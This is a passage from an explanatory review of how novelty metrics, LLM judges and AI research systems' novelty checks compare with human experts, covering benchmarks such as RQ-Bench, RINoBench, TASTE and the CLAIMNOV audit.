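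| Use papers on a distant topic instead | rise | 100 | 99 | 31 | 62 |
| Remove the papers it cites | rise | 59 | 79 | 43 | 46 |
| Keep only the papers it cites | be lower than without them | 59 | 98 | 97 | 63 |
| Keep only the oldest papers | rise | 94 | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| Use only the newest papers | fall | 11 | 44 | 100 | 47 |

No metric satisfied all the axioms consistently. Average scores ranged from 46.5% for SemNovel to 71.5% for relative neighbour density. The two leading metrics almost always detected a copy or paraphrase of the whole paper but were much less reliable when the pool contained only parts of it. Weighting the metrics differently for each axiom raised the average to 90.1%. Developers could not expect the same gain in practice, because they would not know in advance what form a new idea's overlap with earlier work will take.

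The last two rows are hard to interpret because the slices contained only 300 papers. The nearest of 300 papers is usually farther away than the nearest of 1,500, whatever their dates, which could explain most of the contrast between 94% and 11% for the nearest-paper metric. Liu and Zhai used groups of equal size in a revised version of the benchmark. There, the nearest-paper metric rated a paper as more novel against an older group than against the next newer one 60% to 73% of the time. No metric reliably rated a paper as less novel against work published just after it than against work published just before it. In the revision, Liu and Zhai also trace SemNovel's 100% to the way SemNovel redraws its map for every new pool.

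The revised version groups the tests under three broader axioms: redundancy, relevance and temporality. It also adds more systems, most of them built on language models, and a more realistic test. The researchers found 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper, and checked whether adding the earlier paper to the pool lowered the score. The score fell in 25% of cases for the nearest-paper metric and 34% for relative neighbour density. In almost all the other cases it did not change. The earlier paper was typically about the eighth closest in the pool, so it had no effect on a metric that uses only the closest one. More than half of the earlier papers would have affected an average over the nearest 20.

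OpenNovelty, a system that uses a language model to compare individual claims with earlier papers, did much better on planted material. In tests on 100 papers, it found every exact duplicate and more than three-quarters of the cases in which the researchers had spread a paper's claims over several others. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. However, it processes about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) per paper, so running it on thousands of ideas is expensive.

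The axiom about fragments is open to objection because, under the patent test for anticipation, a paper whose parts are scattered among many earlier ones is still new as a whole. Liu and Zhai accept that a combination can be novel and argue only that a paper made of existing claims is generally less novel than one whose claims are all original. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much of a paper is new, but less so if it is meant to show whether anyone has done the same thing before. They also stress that the axioms are only necessary conditions, so a metric could satisfy all of them and still judge novelty badly.

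### The Novelty Indicators Challenge

The largest attempt to test novelty metrics, the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, treated expert opinion as the standard. The UK Metascience Unit, a government-funded team that studies how research works, launched it in September 2025. The organisers argued that the main reason existing measures were not in general use was that nobody had validated them at scale and across fields.

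The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge's *Challenge Statement* asked teams to score tens of thousands of journal papers for novelty by any method they liked, with a £300,000 prize for the team whose scores best matched those of human experts. Thirty teams developed entries. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot*, reports that more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. The organisers did not define novelty in advance, so experts could credit a new theory, method, dataset, discovery or combination of existing ideas. *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) adds that raters received the full text of each paper, that entrants never saw the ratings, and that the evaluators did not know which team had submitted which entry. The evaluators compared the scores with the ratings using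 several statistical tests.

A team from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany won in June 2026 with a system called LENS. A language model reads a paper and some of the works it cites, and reconstructs what researchers knew and what questions were open when the paper appeared. It then identifies what the paper adds and weighs arguments for and against its novelty. LENS gives each paper a score out of 100, with a margin of uncertainty and a written justification. Demes reports that LENS came first on most of the criteria, but the team's press release, *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), says it came first on all of them.

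The result shows that a system which reads papers can predict expert ratings better than the rival entries. One of the organisers, Ben Steyn, who co-heads the Metascience Unit, drew the stronger conclusion that a computer can detect the consensus among experts more reliably than a given human can. This is plausible because individual ratings are so noisy, but Anajama's announcement gives no figures for how closely LENS or a typical expert matched the other experts. The project's leader, Sarah Otner, described the aim more modestly as "good modelling of what (statistically) noisy, disagreeable humans do".

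A system that predicts expert ratings will reproduce any errors that the experts share. LENS also relies on the works a paper cites, so it may miss the paper's closest predecessor if the authors did not know about it. The written justification is probably more useful than the score here, because a reader can check its description of earlier work for omissions.

In autumn 2026, OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, was still collecting opinions on whether to publish LENS scores. Demes notes that the challenge validated LENS only on journal articles. These have full texts, results and reference lists, and most have already passed peer review. An AI research system usually needs a judgement much earlier, when it has only a short proposal and no results. The challenge did not test whether LENS would match experts at that stage.

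## Do language models judge novelty as experts do?

Developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs, to evaluate proposals and research questions. Studies of how well these judges match experts give conflicting results. In one study, the judges and the experts mostly favoured opposite candidates, while in another, a model agreed with reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other.

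### Research questions in RQ-Bench

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested judges on research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals because they do not specify a method. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent, well-cited computer science papers published in journals or conferences. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that had influenced it most, the gaps its authors saw in that work, and its contributions. From these, a model reconstructed the questions the paper had addressed. Human checkers approved all 50 questions they sampled.

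Six models then read the earlier papers and wrote five questions for each case. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also acted as judges. They scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for non-obviousness and for how well it addressed a gap in the earlier work. They did this once with each question alone, and once with the authors' question and the five generated ones side by side. A model won a case if both judges gave its best question a higher score than the authors' question.

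GPT-5.5 did best. Its win rate for non-obviousness was 27.2% when the judges scored questions one at a time and 49.1% when they scored them side by side. For originality it rose from 38.4% to 46.0%, and for addressing a gap from 53.2% to 63.4%. Its losses on non-obviousness stayed at about 14%, so the side-by-side format mainly turned ties into wins.

Taking the best of five generated questions favours the model. If those five and the authors' question were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a generated question would score highest five times in six. A win rate of 49% is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.5's typical question is less obvious than the authors'. The researchers also picked the best question separately for each scale, so no single question had to do well on all three.

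For 50 of the cases, two experts compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness. The table shows how often each evaluator favoured each question.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

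The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, whereas an expert and an LLM judge did so in 22% to 40%. The experts said many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the background papers.

Part of this conflict may come from how the researchers chose the questions. If they used the judges' scores to pick GPT-5.5's best question, they will often have picked one that the judges overrated. This does not explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions, unless the judges are worse than chance at picking good ones. But the authors' questions were hard to beat, since they came from successful papers and a model that had seen the papers' contributions worded them.

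The experts also judged whether questions were obvious, not whether they had appeared in earlier work. The study gives good reason to distrust LLM judges on obviousness, but it does not test whether they would notice that a question is already in the literature.

### Asking about narrowness directly

Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked the same judges how closely each question stuck to a single background paper, dataset or metric. This reversed the result. In the 50 cases the experts had seen, Gemini rated the authors' question as less narrow 82% of the time and DeepSeek 90%.

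The researchers conclude that the judges' verdicts on narrowness align strongly with the experts' on non-obviousness. The two matched in 72% to 76% of cases for Expert 1 but only 46% to 50% for Expert 2, less than the 78% and 56% that always choosing the authors' question would have achieved. Asking about narrowness therefore brings the judges' overall preference in line with the experts', but there is no sign that it helps them tell which particular questions an expert will find obvious.

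A change to the instructions for generating questions gives better evidence that the judges reward narrowness. When the researchers removed some restrictive instructions, Gemini's questions became about as broad as the authors' by its own scoring, and the average originality score it gave them fell from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still found the authors' questions less obvious in 62% and 56% of 50 new comparisons. Embeddings did not reveal the problem either, because the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were.

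### Good reasons and poor scores in RINoBench

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, and compared models with reviewers on 277 of them. They kept only submissions whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by at most one point, then converted the average score to a scale from 1 (nothing new) to 5 (highly innovative). A language model condensed each paper into a short description of its idea and merged the reviewers' comments on novelty into a single justification. The tested models received this description, along with the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that the paper cited, and had to score the idea's novelty and explain the score.

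The models' explanations covered between 75% and 90% of the reviewers' points about what was old or new in an idea, depending on the model. These figures come from using GPT-4.1 to match the explanations to the reviewers' points. Few of the models' points lacked support in the material supplied.

The models performed poorly. The main measure, macro-F1, combines how often a model is right when it gives a particular score with how many of the ideas that deserve that score receive it, averaged over the five possible scores. GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with 17.2 out of 100, but random guessing that used each score as often as the reviewers did would get about 20. The models' average error was between 0.93 and 1.04 points, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time. No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas that deserved a 1.

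Newer models did no better in a follow-up study. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the best macro-F1 was 17.1. The group attributes the poor results to a bias towards the middle of the scale, since the models mostly answered 3 or 4. For models whose internal workings are open to inspection, the group also trained a small classifier to predict the reviewers' score from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. This raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2. The group takes the gain as evidence that models contain more information about novelty than their scores reflect, but the results are only slightly better than random guessing.

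There are several reasons why a model can give much the same reasons as reviewers and still get the score wrong:

- A score requires weighing the reasons. Two people can agree that an idea applies a known method to a new kind of data, and one may call it a minor variation (2) while the other calls it a new combination (3).
- The test of the explanations is lenient. It does not penalise extra points, and the models often added about as many as the reviewers had made in total. A model that lists every plausible similarity and difference will include most of the reviewers' points without having to know which of them were decisive.
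- Schopf and Färber removed ideas if any of the reviewers' points could not be traced to the idea or the supplied abstracts. This makes the test fairer, but it excludes cases in which a reviewer remembered an earlier paper that the authors had not cited.

Neither measure of the scores tests whether models rank ideas correctly. A judge that gave 3 to the weaker ideas and 4 to the stronger ones would have a low macro-F1 but could still be useful for ranking. This may be why RAG-Novelty agreed fairly well with reviewers on papers from the same two conferences, although that test left out the middling papers.

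### A structured method for conference papers

*Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable evidence from a structured method tested on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. The system searches for related papers, including ones the submission does not cite, and keeps the 20 most relevant. GPT-4.1 then summarises each paper's methods, results and claims, compares each of the submission's contributions with the closest earlier work, and writes a short assessment. It is instructed to check the submission's account of earlier work instead of accepting it.

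The system reached the same conclusion about a paper's novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed 62.8% of the time. Its reasoning matched the reviewer's in 86.5% of cases, compared with 65.1% between two reviewers. Afzal and colleagues suggest that reviewers often disagree because each focuses on a different aspect of a paper, while a system that covers every aspect can partly match each of them.

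These figures are probably somewhat too high. GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, turned the reviewers' scattered comments into reference summaries, and decided whether the two matched. The researchers had also designed the instructions after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. When three doctoral students compared assessments directly, they preferred the system's to a human reviewer's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% ties. This suggests that the assessments are reasonably good, but it does not confirm the 75.3% figure.

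The system was more favourable than the reviewer in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%. This bias would make it risky as a novelty check, because it would tend to let through ideas it should reject.

### Checking ideas against a few close papers

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) presents the Idea Novelty Checker, which compares an idea with ten papers. It searches by keyword and by matching passages of text, then uses embeddings to cut the results to 100 papers. A language model picks the ten closest to the idea in purpose, method, evaluation and field of application. GPT-4o then judges whether the idea is novel, guided by 15 expert-labelled examples.

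The checker matched the experts' label on 26 of 32 test ideas (81%). Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. Without the examples, GPT-4o matched 68% of the labels. The researchers also tried the novelty prompts of two AI research systems on the same ideas and papers. AI Researcher's prompt matched 25 labels (78%), only one fewer than the checker, and had a kappa of 0.52. AI Scientist's prompt had a kappa of 0.05 and reached no decision on 18 ideas.

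How the checker selects papers seems to matter much more. In a separate test on 58 ideas that were not new, the full checker rejected 90%. When the language model instead ranked papers by general relevance, the checker rejected only 14%, even though about eight of the ten papers were usually the same. The verdict often seems to depend on one or two papers. Because all 58 ideas were old, the test cannot measure how often the checker would wrongly reject a new one.

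The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68, so the checker came fairly close to that level. But the experts were two of the researchers, and they supplied both the examples and the test labels. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that using the same annotators for both may have given their checker an advantage. For most of the ideas, the experts were also told to judge novelty only against the papers they were given.

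### Smaller comparisons with human raters

Several studies that use LLM judges to evaluate their own idea generators also report reasonable agreement with people. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with annotators about which of two ideas was more original in about 72% of roughly 60 comparisons, excluding ties. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports that an LLM judge's novelty scores differed from experts' combined scores by 1.70 points on average, while individual experts differed from each other by 1.73.

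Comparing a judge's agreement with a combined human score to the agreement between individual annotators makes the judge look better than it is, because a combined score is less noisy than one person's score. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) gives correlations that allow a rough correction. On one of its two novelty scales, individual annotators' scores correlated at 0.42 with each other, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.68 with the average of three annotators. At that level of agreement between annotators, another annotator's scores should correlate with the average at about 0.54. The judge still did better than a typical annotator, but by less than the gap between 0.42 and 0.68 suggests.

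### Safety research proposals in TASTE

Models did much worse on TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026. It tests whether models can predict experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research. The researchers scored overall quality, so the benchmark covers importance and the chance that the project will work as well as novelty.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 questions about safety. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each question, four of them scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

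The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. A strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals in each pair at least two points apart, and no proposal appears more than ten times. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the label. The scores agreed with the label 77% of the time.

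The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were all within two standard deviations of chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the benchmark can show that the models fall short of the experts but provides little evidence of how they rank against each other.

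Some of the errors had little to do with scientific judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Earlier research found that order also affects LLM judges on other tasks, but *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied this kind of instability in judgments of novelty. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

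The researchers' discussions show that they judged proposals on much besides novelty. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how experiments would turn out or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty or of how to combine these criteria. In 9% of cases, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. A low score on TASTE is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise an old idea.

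### Why the results differ

No study varied the task, the available literature, the reference label and the model separately, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. The model's age probably matters least. The structured method and the Idea Novelty Checker did well with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are older than any of the judges in RQ-Bench or TASTE, and results on RINoBench did not improve between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which may be an early sign of progress, but this is one model on 92 pairs.

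Access to literature clearly matters for finding out whether an earlier paper contains an idea, but it is not enough by itself. The models in RINoBench had about 25 related abstracts and still scored badly. Instructions can also make a large difference. GPT-4.1 agreed with the ICLR 2025 reviewers' conclusions only 24.7% of the time with a simple prompt and 71.5% with a better-designed one, before the researchers added the other parts of their method.

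The task and the reference label seem to explain most of the remaining difference. The Idea Novelty Checker's experts mostly judged whether an idea differed from ten particular papers, and the model was given the same papers. The experts in RQ-Bench and TASTE stated preferences that depended on what they found obvious or expected to work, and much of the basis for those preferences was not in the text. RINoBench falls in between because the model has relevant papers but must also predict how strictly reviewers would grade.

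An LLM judge, like a human reviewer, is therefore more useful when it names a close earlier paper than when it only gives a score. Developers who use only the score to rank ideas or as a training reward rely on the part of the judge's output that has matched experts' judgments least consistently.

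## How do AI research systems check whether their own ideas are new?

Most AI research systems judge an idea's novelty before running any experiments. Some search for an earlier paper that matches the idea, while others have a language model rate the idea or rank it against alternatives. When an idea does badly, some systems discard it, some revise it and others leave the decision to a person. In 2026, Liu and colleagues published an audit of seven checks, six of which either rejected a large share of new ideas or missed most disguised copies of existing papers.

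### Searching for a matching paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes a paper about the results. Its language model has up to ten rounds to decide whether an idea is new. In each round the model can search Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and read the abstracts of the top ten results. It is instructed to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and to reject an idea if it finds a paper that overlaps significantly. The system discards rejected ideas and, by default, any idea the model hasn't decided on after ten rounds. In Shahid and colleagues' comparison with expert labels, 18 of the 32 verdicts came from this default, which may partly explain why the check agreed so poorly with the experts.

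In Lu and colleagues' system, the model that writes the ideas also checks them for novelty. In runs across three research areas, the check passed 146 of 154 ideas with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 136 with GPT-4o, 125 with DeepSeek Coder and 108 with Llama 3.1 405B. Lu and colleagues warn that these counts are hard to compare, because a model with a low pass rate may have produced worse ideas or judged them more strictly. Shahid and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which the check passed micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as novel.

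*Chain of Ideas* (2024) describes CoI-Agent, which checks novelty in a reject-and-regenerate loop. The system traces a line of papers that build on one another and has a language model propose the next step. It then retrieves up to 15 related papers, and a model decides whether the idea is similar enough to any of them to "be considered identical". If so, the generator tries again, with the rejected idea as an example of what to avoid. If the search returns nothing, the idea passes.

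Liu and colleagues found no limit on the number of attempts in CoI-Agent, so the loop ends only when an idea passes the novelty check. Repeated attempts make occasional misses more serious. If a generator proposes only old ideas and the check misses 3% of them at random, the chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts is 46%.

Other systems compare ideas with earlier work in different ways. The idea generator from Si and colleagues' 2024 study of expert ratings compares each idea with several papers, one at a time, and rejects it if any of them tackles the same problem with the same approach. SciMON has a model rewrite an idea until its similarity to earlier ideas falls below a threshold, though rewording alone might sometimes be enough. AutoResearchClaw, or ARC, measures how many keywords an idea shares with earlier papers and gives a person a recommendation without blocking anything.

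### Ratings and rankings

In AI Scientist, the model that generates ideas also rates the novelty of each one from 1 to 10, and is told to be "cautious and realistic". In the published log of one run, the model gave its first 17 ideas one 7, nine 8s and seven 9s, which is too narrow a range to help much in choosing between them. All 17 then passed the search-based check, as did an example idea from the developers that had a novelty rating of only 4.

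In ResearchAgent, another idea generator, a reviewing model scores originality from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The generator uses this feedback to revise the idea over three rounds, and the system keeps the version with the highest score. The system never rejects an idea outright, and the reviewing model does not search the literature. ScholarEval, a separate tool for evaluating research plans, compares a plan with retrieved papers one by one and averages the results into a score from −10 to 10.

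Some systems compare ideas with one another instead. Robin, which proposes experiments for laboratory scientists, compiles a literature report on each candidate, then compares the candidates in pairs. Novelty is one of its five criteria, and people use the resulting ranking to choose what to test. AI-Researcher (not the Stanford system that some papers call by almost the same name) has a model, with its search tools switched off, pick the most novel of five ideas, then drops the other four. CoI-Agent also ranks the ideas that pass its check, judging each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

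Ranking ideas avoids the need for an absolute standard, which language models apply badly. A ranking can help a developer spend a limited budget on the more promising ideas. But some idea always ranks first, even if every candidate is old, so only a comparison with earlier work can show that the top idea is new.

### Publication dates as ground truth

Liu and colleagues wanted a test that used dates, as far as possible, to determine which proposals were new. They set a cutoff of March 2026, so a paper that first appeared later could not be in the pool of earlier papers. The models that judged the proposals had all finished training before then, so they could not recognise the later papers from memory.

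The audit contains 1,060 proposals in four sets:

- Disguised papers (400 proposals). These are the disguises of recent conference papers described earlier, four for each of 100 papers, which each check judged with and without the original in the reference pool. The main results use 380 of them, because five papers had no earlier papers to fill their pools.
- Disputed claims (160). These are the ICLR submissions in which a reviewer had attributed a contribution to earlier work, rewritten as proposals. The pool contains the paper the reviewer named and up to 19 others. The evidence here is the reviewer's opinion, not a date.
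- Later-realised ideas (400). Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 3,000 ideas based on 30 papers from NeurIPS 2025. A second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed each idea's contributions and compared them with the eight closest papers from before the cutoff and the eight closest from after it. An idea qualified if a later paper contained at least one of its contributions and no earlier paper contained any.
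- Hybrids (100). Sonnet 4.6 took later-realised ideas and worked the main contribution of one earlier paper into each. A good check should pass the proposal and name that paper.

Dates are harder to dispute than reviewers' scores, but they only establish that a paper is new relative to the pool. A paper from April 2026 may repeat something from 2015 that is not in the 19 earlier papers. If a model's training data includes text from after March 2026, it may include the disguised papers, so the researchers would have to rebuild the sets with a later cutoff to test that model fairly.

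### Catches and false alarms

A check's catch rate is the share of old ideas that it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of new ideas that it rejects. In the table, the first column of figures gives the catch rate and the other two give false-alarm rates on different sets. Every check used Sonnet 4.6 as its judge except ARC, which uses no language model.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original in pool | Disguised papers rejected, original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
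|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 100.0% | 23.9% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 95.3% | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 96.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Si and colleagues' check | 100.0% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 88.9% | 68.4% | 98.5% |
| ARC | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A check that rejected every idea would catch every copy, so Liu and colleagues subtract the false-alarm rate on later-realised ideas from the catch rate. CoI-Agent scores 0.93 and AI Scientist v1 scores 0.48. Si and colleagues' check caught every disguised copy but scores only 0.04 because it also rejected almost every new idea. ResearchAgent scores −0.10 because it rejected new ideas more often than copies.

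Much of the difference probably comes from how much overlap each check tolerates. CoI-Agent rejects only ideas that are practically identical to a paper, while AI Scientist v1 rejects ideas with significant overlap. Si and colleagues' check is also strict because it makes up to five comparisons and rejects an idea after a single match. If each comparison had an independent 10% chance of a false match, the check would reject 41% of new ideas. Rejecting 96% would take a false-match rate of nearly 50% per comparison, so the model must also have been very quick to call two approaches the same.

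A check's results also depend on the model that runs it. When Shahid and colleagues tried the prompt from Si and colleagues' check on their own 32 ideas, its verdicts matched the experts' labels 78% of the time with GPT-4o but only 56% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The audit ran each check with Sonnet 4.6, so its figures might be quite different with the model the check's developers intended.

ARC's results show the weakness of comparing words. ARC caught 90 of the 100 lightest disguises, which mostly reworded statements about finished work as plans, but none of the 300 heavier ones. The other checks that caught many disguises did about as well on the heaviest as on the lightest.

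Three of the rows depend on decision rules that the auditors added. AI Scientist v2, the successor to the original system, searches the literature while drafting an idea but leaves the final choice to a person. ResearchAgent and ScholarEval produce scores without a pass mark, so the auditors counted a ResearchAgent rating of 3 or lower, or a ScholarEval average of zero or lower, as a rejection. With the threshold that best fitted the data, ScholarEval would have caught 94.5% of the disguises and rejected 29.5% of the ideas that were later realised, so its zeros reflect the auditors' threshold more than the tool itself.

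Proposals that are only partly old cause a different problem, because these checks name an earlier paper only when they reject the whole proposal. A researcher with one old contribution and three new ones either has the whole proposal rejected or gets no warning about the old part. Of the 100 hybrids, AI Scientist v1 passed 18, CoI-Agent 76, and Si and colleagues' check none. AI Scientist v1 also rejected 53% of the disputed submissions that ICLR had accepted and 40% of those that ICLR had rejected.

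### How CLAIMNOV scores a proposal

Liu and colleagues designed their own check, CLAIMNOV, to deal with this problem by comparing claims before judging the whole proposal. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts between one and four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, a methodology, a resource or a result. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the pool.
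2. For each claim, the system uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier claims with the same label, with at most one from each paper. It retrieves 10 from a small pool and up to 40 from a large one.
3. GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).
4. The system combines these ratings into a coverage score for each claim and a novelty score for the proposal.
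5. Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, their closest matches with the ratings, and the abstracts of up to eight of the papers. It rejects the proposal if one paper already addresses the same core problem with the same core approach, and names that paper and the claims it covers.

The calculation in step 4 first converts each rating r to e = (r − 1)/4, so that a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1. It then sorts the values from highest to lowest and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

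coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The novelty score subtracts the weighted average coverage a of the proposal's claims from 1:

novelty = 1 − (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weight w is 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a methodology and 0.1 for a resource.

Suppose a proposal has two claims, and the system finds three matches for each. The methodology claim has matches rated 5, 3 and 2, which convert to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so its coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625)/1.75 = 0.75. The problem claim has matches rated 2, 2 and 1, so its coverage is (0.25 + 0.125 + 0)/1.75 = 0.21. The proposal's novelty is 1 − (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.21)/0.6, or about 0.61.

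An earlier paper contains this proposal's entire method, yet the proposal still scores above the midpoint, for two reasons. First, weaker matches reduce the exact match's effect on coverage. A claim with one exact match and nine unrelated ones would have a coverage of only about 0.50, although a single earlier document is enough to show that a claim is not new. Second, the method counts for half as much as the problem. The designers based these weights on their view of AI research and accept that other fields would need different ones.

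Sonnet 4.6 bases its verdict on the evidence behind the score rather than on the score itself. This seems wise, since the ratings did little better than guessing when Liu and colleagues tested them on individual claims that reviewers had called either new or already established. Their AUROC was about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.61 for plain embedding similarity. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the final verdict with a rule that rejects a proposal if its score is below 0.5 or if an earlier claim covers any of its claims at level 4 or 5. That rule would reject the example above. It caught 92% of the disguises and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the later-realised ideas, so the final verdict improves the catch rate by about five percentage points.

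### How well does CLAIMNOV's result hold up?

CLAIMNOV caught 97% of the disguised papers and rejected 1.5% of the later-realised ideas. It also passed 91 of the 100 hybrids, 15 more than CoI-Agent. Its lead over CoI-Agent was much smaller on the disguised papers and later-realised ideas. Many of the proposals come from the same few source papers, and once the researchers allowed for this, the lead on those two sets was small enough to be due to chance.

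It was less successful at finding the old part of a proposal, which was one of the reasons for comparing claims. In the disputed set, its top-ranked paper matched the one the reviewer had named in 21% of cases, compared with 37% for choosing the paper whose embedding was closest to the whole proposal. In the hybrids, it ranked the planted paper first in 25 cases, while an ordinary keyword-based ranking did so in 74. The disputed set is a poor standard, however, because annotators who examined 100 of the disputes found only 40 in which the reviewer was contesting the work's novelty and the researchers had linked the right earlier paper.

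The researchers were evaluating their own method, and their definition of an old idea may have favoured it. CLAIMNOV's final prompt has the model look for the same core problem and core approach. The prompt Opus 4.6 followed to label the later-realised ideas uses almost the same words, as does the prompt for verifying the heavier disguises. AI Scientist v1 applies a different standard, which includes whether the idea contributes enough for a new paper. Some of its "false alarms" may be ideas that were new but too slight, which its developers also wanted it to reject. To check whether they had tuned CLAIMNOV to particular examples, the researchers left out the proposals they had used to design it, and its results changed little.

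A more serious doubt is that ideas labelled "later-realised" may not have been new. Human annotators read 45 of these ideas, each alongside the 20 most similar earlier abstracts, and judged that earlier papers had already done 17 of them. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the 400 ideas were new relative to the pool. They had also tried labels from GPT-5, which left CLAIMNOV's false-alarm rate almost unchanged, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

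If the human annotators are right, 17 of the ideas in this set had already been done and should have been rejected, so a low rejection rate is partly a fault. CLAIMNOV rejected none of those 17, and two of the 28 ideas the annotators confirmed as new. AI Scientist v1 rejected 11 of the 17, but it also rejected 11 of the 28 new ideas, so it still looks much too strict.

Ideas that repeat earlier work but haven't been disguised are a harder test. Opus 4.6 had matched several hundred of the generated ideas each to a single earlier paper that it considered substantially the same. The researchers tested CLAIMNOV on 407 of these ideas, and it rejected 18%. Sonnet 4.6 rejected 55% when it read the eight closest abstracts without the claim-by-claim evidence. This comparison is biased towards Sonnet 4.6, because Opus 4.6 had based its labels on the same eight abstracts. But human annotators checked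 15 of the ideas and agreed that nine had already been done. Of those nine, a version of CLAIMNOV rejected one and Sonnet 4.6 with the abstracts rejected seven. Sonnet 4.6 also rejected three of the six ideas that the annotators considered new.

Across both samples, CLAIMNOV rejected one of the 26 generated ideas that a person had judged already done. The samples are small and not random, and only one annotator read each idea. They are still probably better evidence than the 97% figure of how the check would perform in an AI research system, because such a system is more likely to produce an idea that overlaps heavily with an earlier paper than one that completely restates it. If one generated idea in ten is new and the false-alarm rate is 1.5%, a catch rate of 97% would mean that about 78% of the ideas that pass are new. With a catch rate of 18%, only about 12% would be new, barely more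 than the 10% expected with no check.

The claim-by-claim evidence seems to work mainly by making the judge less likely to reject ideas. On the main test, Sonnet 4.6 with only the abstracts caught slightly more disguises than CLAIMNOV and rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas. Whether CLAIMNOV's greater leniency is an improvement depends on how many of those ideas were really new.

Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises and the generated ideas, and a model may judge its own writing differently from other text. Any such bias affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between checks, because all the checks except ARC used the same judge. Liu and colleagues repeated CLAIMNOV's final step with two weaker models from other companies. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the catch rate fell to 83% and false alarms almost disappeared. With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the catch rate was 88% and the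 false alarm rate was 6.5%. The result therefore does not depend entirely on using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, although Sonnet 4.6 still wrote all the proposals.

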